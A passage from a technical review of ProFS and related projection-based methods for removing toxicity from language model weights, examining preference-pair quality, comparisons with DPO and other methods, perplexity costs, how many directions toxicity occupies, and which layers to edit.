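One of its results fits the literal reading. At the last layer of GPT-2 medium, the top tokens for the top direction include "and", "the" and "a", the kind of words that projecting off $\mu$ should protect. This is only weak evidence, because the method works with MLP outputs, whose average may not encode the same words as the average of the residual stream.

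The ambiguity may do less harm in GLOSS than in ProFS, because GLOSS later keeps only directions whose top tokens include enough words from a list of bad words. This filter would probably remove a direction that contains only stop words. But it wouldn't separate stop words from toxicity in a direction that mixes them, or restore a toxic direction that subtraction had weakened. Anyone reimplementing GLOSS would do better to project off the average non-toxic vector.

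### Does the context really cancel?

Centring removes only one direction, and the rest of the argument depends on the two texts having the same context. Lee and colleagues' method of making the pairs doesn't guarantee this. GPT-2 wrote the non-toxic continuation by choosing the most probable token at every step. For the toxic one, a technique called PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) repeatedly shifted the model's activations in the direction that raised the toxicity probe's estimate. The two texts share an opening, but they can move to different subjects after it.

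Uppaal and colleagues describe the non-toxic texts as extracts from WikiText-2, but a sample in their paper contradicts this. It mentions "President Trump's son" and an interview on "Fox and Friends", although WikiText-2 dates from 2016, before Donald Trump took office. The sample fits Lee and colleagues' account, in which only the prompts came from Wikipedia.

Uppaal and colleagues print four pairs, and none is a clean match. In the pair with the Trump interview, the toxic text is about a rapper in an obscene advertisement. In another, the non-toxic text describes a *Sam & Max* episode in which the characters visit a farm in Minnesota, while the supposedly toxic text reads like a favourable review and contains nothing offensive. The netball text isn't offensive either, and the remaining pair changes subject from a film made of interviews to a dumpster fire. They acknowledge that not all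 the toxic texts are entirely toxic, but point out that the edit works anyway. Four samples are too few to tell how common these problems are among the 24,576 pairs.

If the contexts differ, the subtraction leaves an extra term, $\tilde B(\tilde f_i^+-\tilde f_i^-)$, and centring removes only the part along $\mu$. For example, if the toxic text in the fourth pair of the worked example changes the subject, the difference might be $(4,3,6)$ instead of $(4,3,0)$. After centring, the leading direction is then about $(0,0.61,0.80)$, which is roughly 63 percent topic. The filter turns $(4,3,1)$ into $(4,1.42,-1.08)$, so almost half of the toxic component remains and the topic component changes sign.

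One bad pair has this much influence because there are only four pairs. With hundreds of pairs, the result depends on whether the topic changes point in the same direction. Suppose there are 500 pairs, each with a toxic shift of 2.5 units in the same direction and a topic change of 6 units. The sum of squares along the toxic direction is $500\times 2.5^2=3{,}125$. If the topic changes are spread evenly over 100 directions, the sum along each is only $500\times 6^2/100=180$, and the toxic direction comes first. If they all lie along one direction, the sum there is 18,000, and that direction becomes the first component of the SVD instead.

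The results for GPT-2 medium suggest that unrelated changes of subject mostly point in different directions, although the context doesn't cancel completely. At layer 14, the top tokens for the first two singular vectors are mainly swear words and insults, while those for the third include "disclaimer", "Opinion" and "Statement", and those for the fourth include "nation", "globalization" and "empire". If the factor model held exactly, only toxicity and noise would remain after centring. The themes in the third and fourth lists may partly reflect people's tendency to find patterns in noise, but leftover context is a natural explanation. The edit removes only two directions per layer from this model, so it would not remove the third or fourth vector.

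A difference that recurs in most pairs is more worrying, because adding more pairs doesn't dilute it. Tone is probably one such difference. The non-toxic samples mostly read like encyclopaedia entries or news reports, whereas the toxic ones are chatty and full of opinions, even when they are harmless. The second singular vector at layer 14 has "really" and "kinda" among its top tokens, alongside "damn" and "stupid". In Qwen3-0.6B, *Projecting Out the Malice* finds "kinda" and "gotta" next to obscenities in the top direction of one layer, and "Conference", "Broadcasting" and "Historic" in the top direction of the last layer. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the formal words could belong to the opposite end of a similar contrast. People also swear more in informal writing, so these lists can't separate toxicity from informal tone. In the factor model, $Bf_i$ includes any difference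 that consistently separates the two sides, whether or not it is toxic.

The pairs also depend on one definition of toxicity. Lee and colleagues trained the probe that guided PPLM on comments from a toxic comment classification challenge sponsored by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Detoxify, which scores the edited models, draws on data from three such Jigsaw challenges. An edit based on these pairs may therefore do better on Detoxify than it would with readers or classifiers that define toxicity differently.

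Well-matched pairs would keep the subject, tone, length and final words of the two texts as similar as possible, while ensuring that the toxic text is actually toxic. Any unavoidable mismatch should vary from pair to pair, so the pairs should cover a wide range of subjects. They should also include several kinds of toxicity, since the SVD can't find a direction that never appears in the differences. Swapping individual words, as Wang and colleagues did, matches the context far more closely than generating two separate continuations. But it limits the contrast to offensive vocabulary, so it would miss contempt or threats expressed in ordinary words.

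## How much does it reduce toxicity, and what does it cost?

Uppaal and colleagues edited five models with ProFS and reduced each model's average toxicity score by 6 to 44 percent on prompts chosen to provoke abuse. Perplexity rose by 7 to 10 percent in four of the models and fell in the fifth. Researchers who developed competing methods later tested ProFS on newer models and found similar reductions in toxicity but larger side effects.

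### The comparison with DPO

Uppaal and colleagues gave ProFS 500 preference pairs and DPO 2,000. They drew the pairs at random three times and averaged the results. Besides GPT-2 medium, they edited Mistral 7B, OPT 6.7B, GPT-J 6B and Mistral-SFT, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on example conversations.

| Model | Toxicity, original | DPO | ProFS | Perplexity, original | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
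| GPT-2 medium | 48.00 | 36.36 | 26.83 | 29.70 | 29.86 | 32.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.45 | 36.42 | 30.40 | 7.49 | 7.52 | 7.99 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.45 | 23.96 | 26.03 | 8.22 | 8.38 | 8.83 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.47 | 45.31 | 43.49 | 14.67 | 14.37 | 13.83 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.31 | 43.67 | 37.36 | 13.24 | 13.96 | 14.53 |

ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO in every model except Mistral-SFT. The gap was 9.5 points in GPT-2 medium, more than ten times the standard deviation across runs. In OPT it was only 1.8 points, and the three ProFS runs had a standard deviation of 1.4, so the two methods may be equally ineffective there.

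It isn't clear why the edit hardly reduces OPT's toxicity. The edit doesn't change the bias vectors in OPT's MLP blocks, but that alone doesn't explain the result, because GPT-2 also has such vectors and its toxicity falls the most.

ProFS lowered the original Mistral model's toxicity score by 12 points. For comparison, the Mistral model fine-tuned on conversations scored 9 points lower than the original before any detoxification, even though such fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to answer requests.

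The table shows that ProFS reduces toxicity more than DPO with a few hundred or a few thousand pairs, but DPO may remove more when trained on more pairs. When Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium with DPO on a much larger set of pairs they had built, its toxicity score fell by 54 percent, against 44 percent for ProFS, though the comparison is loose because the scores came from different classifiers. Uppaal and colleagues tuned the rank for ProFS but ran DPO with Lee and colleagues' default settings. In the larger models, they applied DPO through LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights.

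### Perplexity and capability

ProFS usually raises perplexity more than DPO does. In GPT-2 medium, perplexity rises 9.4 percent with ProFS and 0.5 percent with DPO. In Mistral 7B, it rises 6.7 percent and 0.4 percent. Both methods have settings that trade toxicity against perplexity, such as the rank in ProFS and the penalty in DPO for moving away from the original model. The results cover only one setting per method, so we can't tell from them which method would remove more toxicity at the same perplexity.

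Perplexity on Wikipedia text may also miss some of the damage. The non-toxic texts in the preference pairs are written in much the same style as Wikipedia, so an edit based on these pairs should harm that style least. If the edit also removed some of the model's informal style, Wikipedia text might become easier to predict. That could be why OPT's perplexity improved from 14.67 to 13.83, but nobody has tested this explanation. Perplexity on chat logs or fiction would be a useful second check.

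For the four larger models, Uppaal and colleagues also report the average score on seven standard tests:

| Model | Original | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 64.23 | 65.32 | 63.59 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 63.59 | 63.66 | 63.23 |
| OPT 6.7B | 51.57 | 51.55 | 51.80 |
| GPT-J 6B | 51.92 | 52.46 | 52.48 |

Two of the Mistral 7B averages don't match the paper's scores for the individual tests, which average 64.55 for DPO and 63.18 for ProFS. By those scores, ProFS lowered the model's average by about 1.1 points instead of 0.6, which is still a small loss.

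The averages combine gains on some tests with losses on others. After the ProFS edit, all four models scored 0.6 to 2.0 points lower on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but higher on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a description. The largest loss was 3 points, for Mistral 7B on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Many of these changes are within or close to the margin of error for a single test.

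All seven tests have a fixed set of possible answers, and the software checks which one the model gives the highest probability. The model doesn't write anything, so the tests wouldn't detect a fault that appears only in longer text, such as repetition.

### Other detoxification methods

Uppaal and colleagues compared ProFS with three more methods on GPT-2 medium. KTO is a training method like DPO, but it learns from single texts labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. DExperts keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts its next-word probabilities using two other models, one trained on non-toxic text and one on toxic text. Toxification Reversal runs the model twice, first to find a toxic direction in the outputs of the attention heads and then to steer the model away from it.

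They measured fluency as the perplexity of the generated text under GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family. These figures aren't comparable with the Wikipedia perplexities above.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity of generated text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.00 | 18.51 |
| KTO | 41.13 | not given |
| DPO | 36.26 | 18.97 |
| Toxification Reversal | 27.94 | 18.73 |
| ProFS | 26.83 | 19.03 |
| DExperts | 13.87 | 26.43 |

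DExperts removed by far the most toxicity, but its text had 43 percent higher perplexity than the original model's. ProFS raised perplexity by 3 percent and Toxification Reversal by 1 percent. Uppaal and colleagues mark KTO as fluent without giving a number.

ProFS and Toxification Reversal perform almost equally on both measures, so the choice between them depends on their practical requirements. Toxification Reversal needs no preference pairs, but it requires a second pass whenever the model generates text. ProFS avoids the second pass but needs the pairs once. DExperts is also slow, because it runs two additional models alongside the main one.

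Low perplexity is an imperfect sign of quality in generated text, because dull or repetitive text is easy to predict and can score better than livelier text. Perplexity is useful for detecting the kind of incoherence that DExperts seems to cause, but it may not reveal that a model has become repetitive.

### Tests on newer models

*Projecting Out the Malice* includes the widest test of ProFS outside the original paper. It covers recent models from Alibaba (Qwen3), Meta (Llama) and Google (Gemma), with 500 pairs per model for ProFS and 2,000 for DPO. GLOSS had lower toxicity scores than ProFS on these prompts in every model. However, the paper aims to show that GLOSS is better, so there was little incentive to get the best out of ProFS, although the paper reports that ProFS's settings were tuned.

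Besides perplexity on Wikipedia text, the paper also measures fluency by the entropy of the two- and three-word sequences in the model's output. This entropy falls when a model repeats itself. In self-examination, the last method in the comparison, the model checks its own output and tries again if the text seems harmful.

| Model | Toxicity, original | DPO | ProFS | Self-examination | Perplexity, original | ProFS | Fluency, original | ProFS |
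|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.1 | 36.8 | 27.7 | 27.5 | 11.85 | 14.67 | 5.22 | 4.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2 | 39.2 | 31.7 | 24.3 | 10.60 | 12.47 | 5.41 | 5.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 46.9 | 29.2 | 22.7 | 24.2 | 9.67 | 10.75 | 5.59 | 4.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.7 | 27.5 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 9.71 | 11.59 | 5.44 | 4.24 |
| Gemma2-9B | 42.4 | 29.1 | 23.1 | 27.6 | 15.76 | 18.76 | 5.40 | 4.22 |

ProFS reduced toxicity by 30 to 52 percent, so it also works on models other than the ones Uppaal and colleagues used to develop it. It did better than DPO in every model except Llama-3.1-8B.

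The edit degraded the models more than it did in the original paper. Perplexity rose by 11 to 19 percent in four of the models and by 24 percent in Qwen3-4B. Fluency fell by about 22 percent in Llama and Gemma and by 16 to 18 percent in two of the Qwen models, whereas DPO never lowered it by more than 5 percent. Newer models may be more sensitive to the edit, or the settings may have been worse. The results are consistent with either explanation.

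Qwen3-8B had both the smallest reduction in toxicity and the smallest loss of fluency, possibly because the edit left its last eight layers unchanged. The published settings list layers 10 to 28 as edited, out of 36. But these settings are weak evidence for that explanation, because the list contains at least one error. It gives layers 25 to 48 for Qwen3-14B, which has only 40 layers.

The paper also reports results for GPT-J, but these are probably not an independent replication. The toxicity and perplexity of both the original and the ProFS model match the figures from Uppaal and colleagues to the last printed digit. A run with a new sample of pairs would almost certainly have differed slightly, since the toxicity score had a standard deviation of 2.28 across their runs.

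ProFS also reduced toxicity on a second set of prompts, which is some evidence that its effect isn't specific to RealToxicityPrompts. This set has about 1,500 English prompts selected from PolygloToxicityPrompts, a multilingual collection with longer passages. ProFS lowered the score from 61.4 to 38.8 in Qwen3-8B, from 55.2 to 27.3 in Qwen3-14B and from 45.9 to 26.8 in Gemma2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B the score fell from 64.3 to 18.3, a far larger reduction than on the first set, so how much a given edit helps evidently depends on the prompts.

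These scores cover only the first ten tokens of each continuation, about seven or eight words. That is enough to detect an obscenity that completes a sentence, but a continuation that turns abusive in its second sentence would count as non-toxic.

### Asking the model to check itself

Self-examination did about as well as ProFS without changing the weights. It scored lower on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, almost the same on Qwen3-4B, and higher on Qwen3-14B and Gemma2-9B. Perplexity hardly changed, as expected, since the underlying model is the same.

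The method requires extra computation, because the model has to assess every output and, if it rates the text as more than 50 percent likely to be harmful, generate another, up to three times. If the text still fails, the system returns no answer. A refusal contains nothing toxic, so it presumably improves the method's toxicity score, and a system that refused every request would have a perfect score and unchanged perplexity. The paper doesn't say how often the system refused.

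An even simpler method is to put an instruction such as "You should be a responsible AI assistant" before the prompt. Without reducing fluency, this lowered Qwen3-8B's toxicity score from 45.2 to 34.3, close to the 31.7 achieved with ProFS. Qwen3-14B still scored 42.3 with the instruction, compared with 22.7 with ProFS.

ProFS therefore makes most sense when the developer needs to limit computation at run time or plans to release the weights. Users who download a model can easily leave out a warning or a self-check, but the edit is already part of the weights.

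### How much toxicity is left to remove

In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) used ProFS as a baseline under its earlier name, DeTox. They downloaded the edited versions of GPT-2 medium, GPT-J, Mistral 7B and Mistral-SFT that Uppaal and colleagues had released, so they tested those models but not whether someone else could produce equally good ones by repeating the edit.

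Their method also uses a projection, but applies it while the model is running, to the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the next token. They report that adding it to existing detoxification systems, including DeTox, lowered toxicity by a further 8 to 20 percent with similar fluency. It reduced toxicity by 38 percent in the unedited Mistral 7B and 34 percent in the unedited Mistral-SFT. The original paper reports reductions of 28 and 22 percent for ProFS on these models.

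Singh and colleagues were also promoting their own method, and they scored 20 tokens per continuation, so the percentages may not be directly comparable. But one would expect a further reduction, because a projection at the end also removes toxic components that ProFS leaves in the residual stream. The two methods also look for toxic directions in different ways, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the filter's position.

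### A test on broader preferences

Uppaal and colleagues also tested ProFS on a task that covers more than toxicity. They edited Mistral 7B using 500 pairs from HH-Golden, a collection of conversations in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers. GPT-4o mini then scored the edited and original models' answers from 1 to 10. The edited model won 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 74.1 percent for a model trained with DPO on the same number of pairs.

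The 4.1-point difference between the methods may be due to chance. Uppaal and colleagues report neither a margin of error nor the number of test prompts, and even with 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be roughly 2.7 points. The original Mistral 7B is also a weak baseline, since its developers hadn't trained this version to answer questions.

The judge, GPT-4o mini, is another weak point. Uppaal and colleagues found that it agreed with the labels on 93.2 percent of the training pairs. But the preferred answers in those pairs came from GPT-4, and telling GPT-4's polished answers from ordinary ones is much easier than comparing two answers from versions of Mistral.

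The judge's verdicts can be strange. In one printed example, a user asks how to build a fake banking website to steal colleagues' passwords. The original model answers that this is impossible and gives a muddled explanation about encryption. The judge preferred the edited model's reply, a repetitive joke that includes the line "You can't, but you can certainly try, and you'll probably succeed".

It's also harder to explain why the edit should work here. The filter removes both ends of an axis, so it can't push a model towards GPT-4's style. The edit may still help if the original model lies far towards the dispreferred end, because removing the axis would bring it closer to the middle. For this task, the paper doesn't report a control that removes the same number of random directions, which would show how much the choice of directions matters.

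On a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the edited Mistral 7B beat the original in all 19 categories of harm, with win rates from 56 percent for mental manipulation to 88 percent for cybersecurity. The percentages are all even numbers, which suggests 50 test prompts per category. If so, the result for mental manipulation is indistinguishable from a tie, but most of the others are well above chance. There is no comparison with DPO on this dataset.

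### Which models remain untested

The largest model in any of these tests has 14 billion parameters, which *Projecting Out the Malice* lists as a limitation. All the models are dense, so every token passes through the same MLP block at each layer. Many large models instead use a mixture of experts, where each layer has many MLP blocks and sends each token to only a few of them. One could apply the filter to every expert's value matrix, but these papers don't show whether one subspace per layer would work for all the experts.

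The limited testing on chat models is the more important gap, since most people use them. Mistral-SFT is the only model in the main comparison with any training on conversations. Uppaal and colleagues list Zephyr, a Mistral model that also went through preference training, among the models they used, but report no results for it. A well-trained chat model may already avoid most of the abuse that these prompts provoke, so the edit would have less to remove but could reduce fluency just as much.

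The tests also don't cover long conversations, languages other than English, or reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Repetition would be a particular problem for reasoning models, because an error early in the chain can affect everything that follows.

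## How many directions does toxicity occupy?

ProFS removes two or ten directions per layer, depending on the model, and GLOSS removes between 5 and 14 from a whole model. Whether these results show that toxicity is low-rank depends on which of three meanings the term has. There is good evidence that removing a few directions is enough to lower the toxicity score, and weaker evidence that only a few directions in the preference pairs stand out from noise. The experiments don't establish that a few directions contain all the toxicity a model can express.

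### Directions that stand out from the noise

With 500 pairs and GPT-2 medium, the SVD can return up to 500 directions, and the researcher has to choose how many to keep. The traditional tool is the scree plot, which shows the singular values in descending order. Noise produces a long tail of similar values, so the researcher keeps the directions before the "elbow" where the curve flattens.

People can disagree about where the elbow is. Wang and colleagues list the first eight singular values for one of their datasets, comments from Wikipedia's talk pages: 64.8, 21.0, 20.0, 13.4, 13.2, 10.4, 8.8 and 8.5. The largest drop comes after the first value, with smaller drops after the third and fifth, so one could defend keeping one, three or five directions. They kept seven because they found that more brought negligible benefit. On their other two datasets, they also had to adjust the selection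 by hand.

A large singular value doesn't guarantee that a direction matters much for toxicity. Wang and colleagues removed these directions one at a time and counted how many of 2,000 comments, half of them toxic, a classifier labeled toxic. The count was 1,001 before any removal. It fell to 217 without the first direction and to 183 without the fourth, whose singular value is a fifth as large. Removing the fifth direction, which has almost the same singular value as the fourth, raised the count to 1,978. These counts are a crude measure, because removing a direction can push nearly all the vectors to one side of the classifier's boundary. Still, they are a reason not to choose directions by singular value alone.

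Uppaal and colleagues replaced the visual judgement with ScreeNOT, a method that Donoho, Gavish and Romanov published in 2023. ScreeNOT treats the data as a low-rank signal plus noise. It chooses a cut-off for the singular values so that the matrix rebuilt from those above it is as close as possible to the signal, measured by squared error. The user doesn't need to know how strong the noise is, and the noise entries may be correlated. The theory assumes that the noise's singular values settle into a bounded range as the matrix grows, so that a strong signal can rise above them.

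Minimising this error is a different task from counting toxic directions, as Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the signal has a single component $s\,pq^{\top}$, where $p$ and $q$ have length one, and the SVD of the noisy data estimates it as $\hat s\,\hat p\hat q^{\top}$. Discarding the estimate leaves a squared error of $s^2$. Keeping it leaves

$$s^2+\hat s^2-2s\hat s\,(p\cdot\hat p)(q\cdot\hat q),$$

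which is smaller only if $\hat s<2s\,(p\cdot\hat p)(q\cdot\hat q)$. If $s=10$, $\hat s=12$ and both dot products are 0.7, the right-hand side is 9.8, so discarding the component gives the lower error. But projecting weights off $\hat q$ would still remove about half of the squared length of anything written along $q$. A toxic direction can therefore be useful for the edit and fall below the cut-off. The opposite error is possible too. ScreeNOT uses only the singular values, so a recurring difference in topic or tone counts as signal.

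ScreeNOT needs an upper limit on the rank. Uppaal and colleagues set it to 10 because they believed the top few singular vectors contained the toxic information. They applied the method to each layer separately, using 50 pairs. The most common ranks were 2 and 3, and a few layers had rank 4 or 5.

These ranks might have been higher with more pairs. If a direction recurs in every pair, going from 50 to 500 pairs multiplies its singular value by about 3.2, the square root of ten. If the noise were independent across entries, its largest singular value in a matrix with 1,024 columns would be multiplied by only about 1.4. Directions too weak to detect with 50 pairs could therefore stand out from the noise with 500, although some of them might represent topics rather than toxicity.

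### How many directions the edit needs

Uppaal and colleagues used ScreeNOT only to narrow the search for $k$ before cross-validation. Their final $k=2$ for GPT-2 medium is within the range ScreeNOT gave, but their $k=10$ for the four larger models is twice the highest rank it found.

Ten is also the limit Uppaal and colleagues set for ScreeNOT. If their cross-validation stopped there too, it picked the largest available value for all four models, and a larger one might have worked better. They describe no test with $k$ above 10 and give no scores for the values they rejected, so their results can't show that ten directions per layer are enough. *Projecting Out the Malice* doesn't resolve this, because its tests of ProFS also used $k=10$ for five of six models and $k=5$ for Qwen3-4B.

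A larger $k$ can remove more than toxicity. Uppaal and colleagues warn that methods of this kind are very sensitive to the choice of singular vectors, and that a poor choice can badly damage a model. At layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, the third and fourth singular vectors seem to represent topics, so raising $k$ from 2 to 4 would remove those topics along with the swear words.

The rank per layer can also make an edit look smaller than it is. Uppaal and colleagues report editing Mistral 7B from layer 15 onwards, a total of 18 layers. With ten directions per layer, the edit can involve up to 180 distinct directions, or 4.4 percent of the 4,096 dimensions. An appendix to their paper lists layers 20 to 32 instead, which would make the maximum 130. For GPT-2 medium, two directions in each of layers 15 to 24 give at most 20, about 2 percent of the 1,024 dimensions.

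The actual number depends on how much the layers' subspaces overlap. In the earlier worked example, the directions removed from layers 15 and 16 differ slightly, so together they span a plane. The edit therefore affects two dimensions, but it doesn't remove any single direction from both layers. One could measure the overlap by stacking all the removed directions into one matrix and computing its singular values. If the layers mostly shared the same few directions, a few singular values would be large and the rest close to zero.

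With GLOSS's single shared subspace, the total is simply the rank. *Projecting Out the Malice* reports these totals, along with the top tokens of the first two directions:

| Model | Directions removed | Hidden size | Share | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12 | 2,560 | 0.47% | profanity | sexual terms, some profanity |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 4,096 | 0.19% | profanity | mostly profanity |
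| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 5,120 | 0.27% | sexual terms | profanity and pornography |
| GPT-J 6B | 5 | 4,096 | 0.12% | profanity, "albums" | sexual terms, "males", "Females" |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 4,096 | 0.17% | profanity | "male", "female", sexual violence |
| Gemma2-9B | 8 | 3,584 | 0.22% | sexual terms, "actor" | profanity, "UK" |

The paper takes these small shares as a sign that toxicity is concentrated in very few dimensions, but the totals also depend on how GLOSS selects directions. It applies its bad-word filter to candidates from all the layers, runs a principal component analysis on those that remain, and keeps enough components to explain 75 or 80 percent of their variance.

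Both steps affect the count. A direction that expresses contempt in ordinary words never passes the filter. All the candidates have length one, so a direction from a layer where toxicity is faint counts as much as one from a layer where it is strong. The count also depends on the variance threshold, which is a free choice. Suppose ten components explained 40, 20, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2 percent of the variance. A threshold of 75 percent would keep four, 80 percent would keep five, and 95 percent would keep eight. These percentages refer to variance among the selected directions, not to the model's toxicity.

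The results are more informative about how few directions are needed to lower the toxicity score. GLOSS reduced the score by 38 to 54 percent in these six models. Comparing it with ProFS is fairly direct in Llama-3.1-8B, where both methods edited layers 15 to 32. GLOSS lowered the score to 24.5 with seven shared directions, while ProFS lowered it to 29.6 with up to 180 layer-specific ones. Both methods also edited the same layers in Gemma2-9B, where GLOSS reached 22.8 with eight shared directions and ProFS reached 23.1 with up to 230 layer-specific ones. Most of the directions ProFS removes from these models therefore seem to contribute little to the reduction.

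The choice of directions matters as well as their number. As a control, *Projecting Out the Malice* removed the same number of random directions at right angles to the toxic ones. In all six models, the toxicity score stayed within 1.4 points of the original. In Qwen3-8B, however, the control raised perplexity from 10.60 to 13.83, while removing the toxic directions raised it only to 11.38. The control's increase is much larger than one would expect, because eight random directions contain on average only 0.2 percent of a vector's squared length.

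None of these totals is a clear limit on the number of toxic directions. When *Projecting Out the Malice* removed more components from Qwen3-14B, the toxicity score fell further, but perplexity rose. The choice of rank therefore depends partly on how much of a rise in perplexity the developer will accept.

### Whether kinds of toxicity have separate directions

Profanity, threats, attacks on someone's identity and implied insults are different kinds of toxicity, so they might have different directions. The top tokens of the singular vectors provide some clues.

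At layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, the first two directions are still toxic and the next two still represent topics when a different set of 500 pairs is used. At layer 16, the third vector also looks toxic. Its top tokens include "genitals", "sexually" and a form of the verb "rape", along with the harmless "nearby" and "adjoining". The fourth, with "additional", "manually" and "instructions", seems unrelated to toxicity. Since the edit uses $k=2$ at every layer, it leaves the third direction at layer 16 in place, even though Uppaal and colleagues label it toxic.

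*Projecting Out the Malice* describes a similar division across its six models, with mostly profanity in the first direction and sexual or offensive content in the second. The token lists only partly match this description. In Qwen3-14B and Gemma2-9B, the sexual terms appear in the first direction, and in Qwen3-8B profanity dominates both. Some directions also include ordinary words such as "male", "Females" and "biological", so removing those directions could affect neutral text about sex and gender.

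These lists suggest that profanity and sexual content are at least partly separate. But the SVD doesn't necessarily give each kind of toxicity its own direction, because singular vectors must be at right angles to each other and the directions for two kinds may overlap. Suppose that threats shift the vectors along a direction $a$ and insults shift them along $b$, that both directions have length one, and that their cosine similarity is 0.6. With equally many threats and insults, the singular vectors are the eigenvectors of

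$$aa^{\top}+bb^{\top},$$

which point along $a+b$, with eigenvalue $1+0.6=1.6$, and along $a-b$, with eigenvalue $1-0.6=0.4$.

The first singular vector is therefore an even blend of threats and insults. The second has threats at one end and insults at the other. A list of top tokens covers only one end, so a reader could conclude that the second direction represents threats alone. Removing only the first direction would remove 80 percent of the squared length of both $a$ and $b$, so a rank-one edit could considerably lower the scores for both threats and insults, even though they have different directions.

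None of these token lists shows a separate direction for threats, identity attacks or implied insults, but that is only weak evidence that such directions don't exist. *Projecting Out the Malice* gives the top tokens of only the first two directions in each global subspace, and its filter favours directions that promote words on the bad-word list. Some threats, such as "I know where you live", consist entirely of words that are harmless on their own.

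A more direct test is to sort the preference pairs by kind of toxicity, estimate a subspace from each group, and measure the angles between the subspaces. One could also build an edit from the profane pairs alone and check whether it reduces threats. Detoxify already gives separate scores for obscenity, threats, insults and identity attacks, so this experiment wouldn't need a new classifier. If the edit lowered only the obscenity score, you couldn't tell from a single average toxicity score that the method had failed to reduce the other kinds.

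### Whether a few directions contain all the toxicity

If a small subspace contained all the toxicity in a set of vectors, removing it would leave nothing to distinguish toxic texts from non-toxic ones. Wang and colleagues come closest to testing this. On reader comments from the Civil Comments platform, their classifier recognised 834 of 1,000 toxic comments before they removed a seven-dimensional subspace, and none afterwards.

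The projection may simply have moved every comment to the non-toxic side of the classifier's boundary, rather than removing all the information about toxicity. Wang and colleagues had trained the classifier on the original vectors, so after such a shift it would find no toxic comments even if the two groups were still easy to tell apart. The classifier also stopped flagging the 300 non-toxic comments it had wrongly called toxic before, which fits this explanation. Testing for a complete loss of information would require training a new classifier on the edited vectors. If it did no better than chance, that would be much stronger evidence that the subspace contained all the information about toxicity, or at least all that this type of classifier can use.

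The high accuracy of Lee and colleagues' single-direction probe doesn't establish how many directions toxicity occupies either. If several directions carry overlapping evidence of toxicity, any one of them might be enough for classification, and removing it would leave the others.

Some toxicity survives the edit in language models that generate text. When Singh and colleagues added their projection of the final hidden state to models already edited with ProFS, the toxicity score fell from 34.8 to 29.7 in Mistral 7B and from 42.3 to 34.0 in GPT-J. Some of this toxicity may have been in directions that ProFS missed, or unedited parts of the model may have written it along the directions that ProFS did remove, so the drop doesn't prove that toxicity occupies more dimensions than ProFS removed.

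In GPT-2 medium, adding Singh and colleagues' projection made almost no difference to the model edited with ProFS, which scored 24.5 without it and 24.6 with it. But the projection also lowered the unedited model's score only from 54.3 to 53.9, so it evidently removed little of the toxicity there. The result therefore doesn't show that two directions per layer captured all the toxicity in this model.

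Comparing the directions from the two methods would help explain the results for the larger models. If the directions that Singh and colleagues removed lie mostly within the ProFS subspaces of the last few layers, the remaining toxicity probably came from parts of the model that ProFS doesn't edit. If those directions are nearly orthogonal to the subspaces, ten directions per layer were too few, or the preference pairs didn't reveal the right ones.

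## Which layers should be edited?

The evidence favours leaving the lowest layers unedited and starting somewhere in the middle of the model. It is less clear how far up the edit should go. In GPT-2 medium, the best-tested case, editing through the last layer reduces toxicity the most, but stopping four layers earlier achieves most of that reduction with a much smaller increase in perplexity.

### Five ranges in GPT-2 medium

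Uppaal and colleagues edited five ranges of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations across runs.

| Layers edited | Toxicity score | Change | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.00 | – | 29.70 | – |
| 1–24 | 49.80 (1.10) | +1.80 | 46.25 (5.99) | +16.55 |
| 1–10 | 74.63 (9.61) | +26.63 | 38.41 (2.47) | +8.71 |
| 5–15 | 44.81 (1.97) | −3.19 | 30.06 (0.18) | +0.36 |
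| 10–20 | 32.04 (1.57) | −15.96 | 30.37 (0.19) | +0.67 |
| 15–24 | 26.83 (0.89) | −21.17 | 32.50 (0.28) | +2.80 |

Editing layers 1 to 10 made the model far more toxic, so removing a supposedly toxic direction is not always safe. The harm probably comes mostly from editing layers 1 to 4, because editing layers 5 to 15, which include the other six layers, hardly changed perplexity and slightly lowered toxicity.

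Uppaal and colleagues conclude that editing only the higher layers best preserves the model's capabilities. It does preserve them better than editing ranges that include the lowest layers, but editing layers 15–24 raises perplexity more than editing layers 5–15 or 10–20. Editing layers 10–20 achieved three-quarters of the reduction in toxicity that editing layers 15–24 did, with about a quarter of the rise in perplexity. Both differences are large compared with the variation across runs.

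The test doesn't include 15–20 or 10–24, so it can't separate the effect of adding the last four layers from the effect of leaving out layers 10 to 14. The score for 15–24 is also the paper's main result for this model. If the same prompts were used to choose the range and report the result, that score makes the method look slightly better than it is, though the bias should be small with only five ranges and a 5-point lead.

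### What the leading direction represents at each layer

Uppaal and colleagues chose the middle and upper layers because earlier work, including a study by Geva and colleagues, found that lower layers process shallow features of a text and higher layers process its meaning. Toxicity depends on meaning, so if this is right, the SVD should find it only in the middle and upper layers.

*Projecting Out the Malice* provides a way to check this. It applies the SVD to 500 pairs at each layer of two small models and lists the top tokens of the leading direction for some layers. Layer numbers here start at 0, so the last is 23 in GPT-2 medium and 27 in Qwen3-0.6B.

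| Model | Layer | Top tokens of the leading direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0 | "Painter", "proper", "favour" |
| | 3 | sexual and scatological words, "kittens" |
| | 13 | profanity, "bag", "weed", "dragon" |
| | 14 | profanity |
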